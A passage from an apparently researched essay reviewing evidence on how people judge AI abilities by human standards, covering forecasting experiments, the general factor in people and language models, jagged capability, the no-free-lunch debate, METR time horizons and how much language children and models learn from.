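Among participants who never learned the real scores, those with a human partner expected the partner to get 0.8 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and those with an AI partner expected it to get 3.0 more. The others saw the real scores after every set, but after 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. They also expected an AI's scores on different topics to be more closely correlated than a person's, although the scores of AIs and people varied in much the same way.

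Participants who thought they had done badly on a set lowered their estimate for a human partner but hardly changed it for an AI. The statistical model that best fitted their estimates for humans started from their own ability and added a difference. For AI partners, a model that left out the participant's own ability fitted slightly better. This is evidence against the simplest version of self-projection, in which people expect a machine to do as well as they would themselves. They may still rely on what they know about people in general.

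### Do people expect hard questions to be hard for a machine?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people rely on their knowledge of what humans find difficult when they judge AI. Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty. A question's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right.

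The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, which was nearly right. But participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions and 65% of the hardest, overrating it on easy questions and underrating it on hard ones. Forecasts for people fell about twice as steeply as questions got harder. Participants who were most optimistic about the random person, however, produced almost the same slope as those forecasting for ChatGPT. People may therefore have treated ChatGPT as a human who is very good at mathematics, rather than thinking that human difficulty mattered less to it.

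Dreyfuss and Raux describe the projection with a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the person judges the AI on its own terms, and if λ is 1, they assume that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI. The value of λ also affects what they learn from a single answer. Suppose a strong pupil solves 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 10%. The weak pupil is 20 times as likely to fail an easy question, but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one. Failing an easy question is therefore much stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one. Similarly, solving a hard question is much stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one.

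Participants applied this reasoning to ChatGPT when they saw whether it had solved one question and then revised their forecast for another. According to the fitted trend, solving a question that 90% of people miss raised the forecast by about 13 percentage points more than solving one that 10% miss. After failures, the difference was about 6 points. This was a mistake for the ChatGPT of 2023, because failing an easy question revealed no more about it than failing a hard one. Still, someone who had never seen the model's results could reasonably expect a program that learned from human writing to have trouble where humans do.

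### Do people learn better from experience?

In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a mathematics question to a human or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. Half the questions came from an easy set and half from a hard set. Humans scored 78% on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI scored 66% on both. The best policy was to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

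Half the participants saw an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and came with human-like descriptions. The other half saw a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of those with the human-like AI wanted to use it for both sets, compared with 15% of those with the black box. In the human-like group, 55% found the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group. The groups were small, but the researchers assigned people to them at random, so the result is fairly good evidence that human-like presentation caused some of the errors.

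Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. In each one, Dewey answered the wrong question, but some mistakes were more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is at least on the subject, while advice on baby food is bizarre. Other parents had rated the paired answers as equally unhelpful, yet trust fell 75% more after the bizarre mistakes. Only 39% of the parents who saw those mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, against 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. The difference in actual use afterwards, 1.3% against 3.3%, is much weaker evidence because it comes from roughly 6 people against 15. A bizarre answer from a human adviser would be a sign of serious confusion, but Dewey gave such answers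 only occasionally and answered most questions well.

A more recent experiment did not find the expected penalty for easy mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain.

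The two sets of results may be compatible. Failures on all the simplest diagrams form a pattern that people can learn, whereas ChatGPT's failures were spread evenly across levels of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues point out that people readily rely on calculators, which are very unlike humans, because they know what calculators can do. Errors on easy tasks did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones, and a follow-up analysis found tentative evidence of an effect on bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. If that effect holds up, projection may be partly a habit of people who are new to AI.

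### What one answer suggests about the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict its performance on a quite different one (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, 2024). Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

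For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A model's correct answer about a television comedy, for example, was unlikely to change anyone's view of its arithmetic. When people did generalise, they did so predictably. BERT, a small language model trained on the judgements, could predict which pairs would change people's minds with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

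These habits can make a better model worse to use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is better, but a user who sees it handle the advanced questions will probably trust it with the simpler ones and get wrong answers. Real models had similar gaps. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

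The team then compared eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of human judgements. The score rewarded confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. For users willing to rely on a model when they were more than 50% sure of it, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who needed to be 99% sure, wrong answers counted far more, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca 7B scored highest, at 0.392. That gap is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated people. The experiment is good evidence about how people generalise but only weak evidence that stronger models mislead them more.

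### Newer models and more experienced users

Most of these experiments used models that are now obsolete. AI has since become far better at mathematics, and a current model would probably answer nearly all of the 414 school questions correctly. People who expected it to do well on the easy ones would be right, whatever their reasoning.

The mismatch has moved to other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes people's poor predictions to abilities that AI lacks. People often notice when they have made a series of mistakes and change their approach, so they can recover even if they are weaker than an AI at each step. Someone who assumes that an AI monitors itself in the same way will misjudge how it copes with long tasks. Such a prediction can be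 checked by asking whether the AI has the ability it relies on, though the paper assumes, without demonstrating, that the missing abilities explain the uneven performance.

Users have changed too. Few people had much experience of chatbots in early 2023, but more than a billion now use AI. Vafa and colleagues expected people's ways of generalising to change with familiarity and recommended repeating the measurements. People's judgments of AI aren't always poor, either. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict when and how an AI would misclassify an image, although some of its mistakes still surprised them.

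### Beliefs about AI and ratings of its logic

People might also misjudge an answer after reading it. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 students in Shenzhen to rate the logic of two short Chinese texts on why children lack critical thinking. Baidu's model Wenxin Yiyan wrote one, and a student wrote the other. Nobody told the participants which was which, but about nine in ten guessed correctly. On a five-point scale, the AI text averaged about 3.5 and the student's about 3.9. Participants who preferred the student's text tended to overlook its weak reasoning, while those who preferred the AI text often accepted evidence the AI had made up.

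In a second study, with 204 usable responses, the researchers added 23 statements about AI writing. Participants' opinions about the logic of AI writing were related to the difference between their two ratings. Cun and colleagues conclude that beliefs about whether machines can think distort people's judgement of what machines write.

The evidence for this is poor. Participants seem to have answered the questions about AI writing after reading and rating the texts, so the texts may have shaped their opinions. With only one text of each kind, nobody can separate a bias against AI from a dislike of that particular essay. The published averages also contradict the conclusion, since participants who rated the AI text lower had a better opinion of AI's logic than those who rated it higher, although the columns may be mislabelled. A better test would give everyone the same text and tell a random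 half that an AI wrote it.

### From survey participants to expert forecasters

These experiments don't justify dismissing experts, whether they expect AGI to resemble people or to differ from them. The participants were mostly online workers, parents and students, who spent a short time predicting what an existing system would do. An expert forecasting AGI may know how the systems work, can spend years on the question, and will face criticism from colleagues. But the expert gets no quick feedback, and Kelly's participants kept some of their errors even with feedback after every set. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more, and neither does Kasparov's case, since he was an expert on chess, not computers.

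Dreyfuss and Raux had ChatGPT's answers to all 414 questions, so they could also tell when a participant's prediction was wrong. Nobody can check predictions this way for a system that doesn't exist yet. Tasks that are hard for people might also be hard for that system if the cause is the same for both. A long proof, for example, gives any reasoner more chances to make a mistake.

An expert's belief could be true even if the expert arrived at it by projection. Cannell may have first thought of a curious AI because people are curious, but he argues that no learner can cope with a complex environment without curiosity, and critics have to answer that argument whatever inspired it.

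Forecasts about the next generation of models would be easier to study. Researchers could ask experts which tasks a model will manage, record their reasons and score the forecasts after its release. They could then compare the experts with a method that doesn't rely on intuition. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes one that measures a system's memory, perception and reasoning and matches them to what each task demands.

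## Abilities that go together in people and come apart in machines

Users who trust a model with easy problems because they have seen it solve hard ones are applying a rule that works well for people. Someone who does well on one mental test will probably do well on others, which is partly why employers care about degrees in subjects unrelated to the job. Whether the rule also works for machines depends on why it works for people.

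### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained these correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence that the same pattern appears in many populations and cultures, and that g predicts how well people do in education and at work. When researchers calculate g from two different sets of tests, the results correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests barely matters.

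To calculate g, psychologists take a weighted sum of the test scores, choosing weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, the sum captures this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

When ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, their first principal component accounts for 46% of the variance in standardized scores, compared with 10% if the tests were unrelated. In human data the share is usually between 40% and 60%.

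The calculation doesn't show why the scores correlate. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen later linked it to the brain's speed or efficiency. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that tests could correlate without any single ability behind them. If the mind has thousands of small independent elements and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about half the elements that each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. In more recent theories, abilities also strengthen one another as a child grows up. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

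All these explanations rely on facts about human brains and how they develop. The explanations also show why exams are useful. A person who passes a hard law exam can almost certainly read closely, remember a great deal and follow an argument, because people have few other ways to pass.

### What an exam result means for a machine

A language model may pass in other ways, because its training text can include past exam papers and worked answers, and developers can train it on thousands of similar questions. François Chollet has long argued that a developer with enough data can make a model good at a test without giving it any general ability to reason.

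Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that such puzzles are at best correlated with wider abilities in humans. That correlation has to be checked again for any other kind of test-taker.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested up to ten models on a version of Raven's matrices, a standard measure of abstract reasoning in people. The test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. The models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average performance on general benchmarks. Across six models, those scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test made of visual puzzles. An average of Raven's matrices and two other psychological tests correlated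 at 0.86 with the general benchmarks. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that a single test is a much worse guide to a model's general performance than several tests combined.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found in *On the Measure of a Model* that the models that did better on ARC puzzles were not necessarily the ones users preferred on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers.

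A test can also fail because the test-taker solves it in an unexpected way. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and could then sort new ones. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. In a 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants researchers to test AI as psychologists test babies and animals, without assuming that a right answer has the usual explanation.

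### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that many things that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes Moravec's 1998 description of human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec compared growing computer power to a flood that had covered the lowlands and reached the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

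Moravec's explanation is that human abilities are strong where they have long mattered for survival. People find walking easy and long division hard because evolution refined walking over hundreds of millions of years and never selected for long division. A machine has no such history, so how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be to engineer.

Machines did match people at theorem proving before hand-eye coordination, as Moravec expected, but they matched people at conversation earlier than his ordering of abilities suggests. He was thinking of machines in general, whereas language models learn from text, which contains a vast number of conversations and hardly any record of what muscles do when someone catches a ball. For these models, the amount of relevant data and the ease of checking answers probably each predict difficulty better than the evolutionary age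 of the ability. Ease of checking matters because reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answers.

### Jagged ability

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy called the unevenness of language models "jagged intelligence" and noted that it isn't always obvious which tasks a model will fail. He said that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities, by contrast, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

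The Indian Express gives an example from early 2026. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. By then, models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A likely explanation is that advice about short distances nearly always favours walking, and the models followed that pattern without accounting for the need to bring the car. The question is now a poor test, because it became famous and later models may have trained on discussions of it.

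A model can also have broad knowledge and still guess when it should decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, even though Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index. (Astra ran at its maximum effort setting and Carbon at a high one, so the comparison is not exact.) Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a related difference: when judging the reliability of news sources, models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

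Some gaps close quickly. In the spring of 2026, according to The Indian Express, leading systems couldn't master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, all of which an average untrained person could solve. Chollet, who created the test, said that AI had many skills but no general intelligence. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra was solving most of the puzzles. The earlier failure was real, but it was a bad basis for predicting what AI would be unable to do six months later.

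### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, argue against the common picture of AI progress as a climb from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so two people can choose equally sensible weights and calculate very different scores for the same system.

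Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 5 in long-term memory, while a person scores 60 in both. With equal weights, the person has the higher average, 60 to 50. If mathematics counts three times as much as memory, the model has the higher average, 72.5 to 60. But if one person scores 80 and 75 and another scores 60 and 55, the first ranks higher whatever the weights. Most comparisons between people are closer to this second case because human abilities are correlated, which is why psychologists can use different tests and still get nearly the same g.

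Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". They expect strange intelligence to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes in the same subject. For example, an image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such a mistake would put the classifier far below any person on a single scale of intelligence, although researchers led by Andrew Ilyas showed in 2019 that classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to real features that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, but they don't prove that humans lack general intelligence.

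They conclude that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, settles whether a system has general intelligence. This seems right for a single result, but a long series of failures of the same kind does show that the system is unreliable at that kind of task, and some kinds of task matter enormously.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weaker where they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner to argue that skills correlate poorly even within people, because the evidence for g shows that they correlate fairly well. They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. A difference in architecture is a good reason to expect AI to overtake people in an unfamiliar order, but it doesn't show that any particular human advantage will last. If a machine did surpass people at every task anyone cared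 about, the problem of weights would disappear, since the machine would score higher under any weighting.

### Are people general at all?

Yann LeCun has long held that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people are specialists who can't see their own limits. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder and two other colleagues, argues that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people call these abilities "general" because they rarely think of the tasks they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, since a program that easily beats him is not especially hard to write.

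Yampolskiy points out that AI can estimate someone's age and predict whether they smoke from a picture of their retina, which no person is known to have learned to do. He also notes that people are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the scene. A neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would learn as well from pictures scrambled this way as from normal ones, but it would learn more slowly from normal pictures than a network designed to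 process neighbouring inputs together.

In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that, like Turing machines, they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him.

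Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time and memory, and that under real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true but proves little, because the number of possible problems, like the number of possible minds, is a poor guide to the ones that matter. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer to every string of ten binary digits has 1,024 answers to fill in, so there are 2^1,024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of them have no pattern, and nobody will ever want to compute them.

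Hassabis's argument also has a weakness. A person with a pencil and endless patience could carry out the steps of any chess program without being good at chess. The disagreement is about how much a mind can learn in a realistic time, and on that measure people fall between universal and narrow. They can't echolocate as well as bats, but they have learned to fly aircraft and walk on the Moon, although evolution didn't prepare them for either.

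### No free lunch

Chollet and LeCun both support their view with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning or searching does better than any other. For example, suppose someone has to predict the third of three coin flips from the first two, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. Whatever the first two flips were, one of the two remaining sequences ends in heads and the other in tails, so every method of prediction is right half the time.

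In its reply to Chollet, MIRI objects that the real world doesn't produce all sequences equally often. If it did, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would still be equally likely to land tails next. MIRI compares several ways of predicting flips. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which learns from the flips so far:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

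After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives tails a chance of 1/6. The table shows each method's total loss over 1,000 flips. The loss uses the same penalty that developers use in pretraining, and lower is better. The figures for the two random coins are averages.

| Method | Fair coin | Coin with 73% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% heads | 693 | 693 | 693 |
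| Always 73% heads | 812 | 583 | 977 |
| Laplace's rule | 696 | 586 | 640 |

The specialist beats Laplace's rule by only 3 points on the fair coin it was made for, and it does badly on the others. When the coin is biased, Laplace's rule wins by over 100 points. A person would be more general still. Someone who noticed the repeating pattern after a dozen flips would have a loss of about 8 by then and almost none afterwards. MIRI puts Solomonoff induction beyond a person, at the far end of the range. This idealised method considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours those with short programs, but no real computer can run it.

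So it makes sense to call one learner more general than another, as long as we compare them in worlds with patterns. In a second version of the argument, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues say that a system that spreads limited energy over endlessly many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own effort, but Laplace's rule handles every coin bias with the same calculation. How far this extends beyond coin flips is an empirical question. Chess programs still beat language models at chess, so specialising clearly helps in some areas.

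### Definitions built on human psychology

Several teams have tried to make AGI measurable using the categories that psychologists apply to people. The best known result, *A Definition of AGI* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives each of its ten domains equal weight, so a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%. This is strange for a test based on human abilities, because an adult who could form no new memories would need constant care. Google DeepMind's 2026 list of ten faculties, which runs from perception to social cognition, partly avoids this problem because it compares systems with adults on each faculty.

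Both lists assume that human categories are the right ones for machines. The domains in the Hendrycks definition come from a theory that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people. Krakauer found hints of a different grouping in the scores of 19 language models, after removing what all the tests had in common. Competition mathematics scores rose and fell with graduate-level science scores, and school mathematics scores with those for writing short programs, though the Hendrycks definition treats mathematics as one domain. The sample is small, and the tie between competition mathematics and science was much weaker among the models of mid-2024 than among earlier ones, but an average score in "mathematics" may not describe a single ability in a machine.

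Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues reject definitions tied to human abilities and would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". This is the ability to learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and to learn useful skills they lack. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and people will mostly choose tasks that matter to people. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes, more modestly, that a claim to generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs and what resources are available. He also proves that a small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system that previously counted as general. That is a good reason to publish the mix along with the score, and human abilities are one reasonable basis for choosing it.

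### A strong common factor across models

Scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly across models than scores on different tests do across people, even though abilities separate easily in machines. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed 591 models and found that a general factor explained 66% of the variation between them. The largest recent study, by Haznitrama and colleagues, found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

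Krakauer reports a higher figure of 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of that comes from progress over time, since newer models do better than older ones on everything. When he removed the trend, the figure fell to 77%. He also suggests that the factor is breaking up as developers build models that specialise in long reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. The second figure is based on only four models, so the decline may not be real.

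The general factor in language models probably has different causes from g. A company that spends more on data and computation improves its model at nearly everything, and most companies train similar networks on much the same internet text. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the number of weights accounted for only a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Ilić and Gignac add that models don't get tired or lose concentration, which makes their scores more consistent than people's, and that the benchmarks covered a narrower range than a full intelligence test. They prefer to say the factor measures achievement, not intelligence.

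Models' test scores can have a strong common factor even when their abilities are very uneven by human standards. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 98 on a mathematics test, and 20, 30 and 38 on a test of common sense. The correlation is perfect, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet each model scores 60 points higher in mathematics than in common sense, while an ordinary person might score 40 and 95. Factor analysis can't detect this gap, because it first rescales the scores on each test using the average and spread of the models that took it. The common factor is therefore good evidence that a model that beats its rivals on several benchmarks will beat them on another, but not that a model that matches people on several benchmarks will match them on another.

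Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in one study. In one test, players search boxes for hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes that can't contain one. Memory was the hard part for the eleven human participants, who scored 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a list of them. The models always had the list, but several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score on pictures rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words, which contained no new information. Eight of the ten models tended to do relatively well where people struggled, or showed no relation to the human pattern. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human pattern of difficulty about as closely as people matched each other. If that continues in newer models, human difficulty may become a better guide to machine difficulty,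 at least on tests like these.

### How long a task takes people

The best evidence that human difficulty already predicts machine difficulty comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

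chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

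Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate was very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because the model could do most of the tasks METR had. METR has since added longer tasks and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

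Some causes of a task's length apply to both people and machines. A long task has many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. A person or model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. METR leaves out tasks that are long only because they repeat something short, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Other causes of length apply mainly to people. For example, people have to look up facts that a model already has in its weights, so some tasks that are long for a person are easy for a model.

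This may explain why the time a task takes a person is a good guide to AI performance on average but a much worse one for a single task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects time horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurements to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons grew at similar rates from very different starting points.

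In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group, and that the tasks are too tidy. A program can score all of them, none involves working with other people, and few penalize mistakes. Data from inside AI companies suggest that this tidiness matters a lot. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied much more with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents inside OpenAI reach 80% reliability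 only on tasks of about 16 minutes, a thirty-third of the length he gets by extrapolating from METR's results. His estimate depends on those allowances, but even a much smaller gap would mean that a one-week horizon is not equivalent to a week of ordinary office work.

METR's latest tests also include work that needs judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, needs a quick and reliable way to score each attempt. If the lack of one is holding models back, they should improve at judging arguments once developers find a good way to score those judgments.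 Choosing a research direction will be harder to train, because it can take years to learn whether the choice was good.

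## Learning in people and in machines

One of the earliest detailed proposals for a machine that learns already included scoring the machine's attempts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead, and then educating it.

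### Turing's child machine

Turing guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that programmers could therefore imitate it fairly easily. They would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that fixes it.

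Turing planned to use rewards and punishments, but he saw that they carry very little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. The teacher therefore needed another way to communicate, such as instructions in a language. Turing also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil.

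This describes fairly well how developers now work. They try one network design after another and understand only part of what training produces. Pretraining gives more feedback, since every token of text corrects the network a little, while reinforcement learning may give a single score for a long attempt.

Turing based his worst guess on human learning when he assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. His comparison of a child's brain to a blank notebook was also doubtful. It fits a network with random weights much better than it fits a baby. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum argues that people are intelligent from the start, first at simple things and then at more complex ones, whereas AI can "start very dumb and become very smart".

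### How much language each learner gets

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old has met about 100 million words, and that Meta's model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The ratio is

15,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 150,000

(The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give slightly more than five.)

The figure for the child is the right order of magnitude, though probably a bit high. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate of 13,000 words a day, which comes to 19 million by age four and about 62 million by thirteen. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a 20-year-old might have met anywhere from 30 million words, after growing up with little speech and no books, to 400 million, after hearing a great deal of speech and reading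 two or three books a week.

The figure for the model is out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, released in April 2026, on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

| Person | Words met | Llama 3's data, as a multiple | V4-Pro's data, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-old, 13,000 words a day | 19 million | 790,000 | 1,700,000 |
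| 13-year-old | 100 million | 150,000 | 330,000 |
| 20-year-old, little speech and no reading | 30 million | 500,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 20-year-old, much speech and heavy reading | 400 million | 37,500 | 82,500 |

A token is on average about three quarters of an English word, so counting words for both people and models would lower these multiples by about a quarter. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* estimates that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to acquire language. At 13,000 words a day, the person would hear about 440 billion words in that time, roughly the size of a 2020 model's training set. Hearing Llama 3's training data at the same pace would take about three million years.

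### What the ratio leaves out

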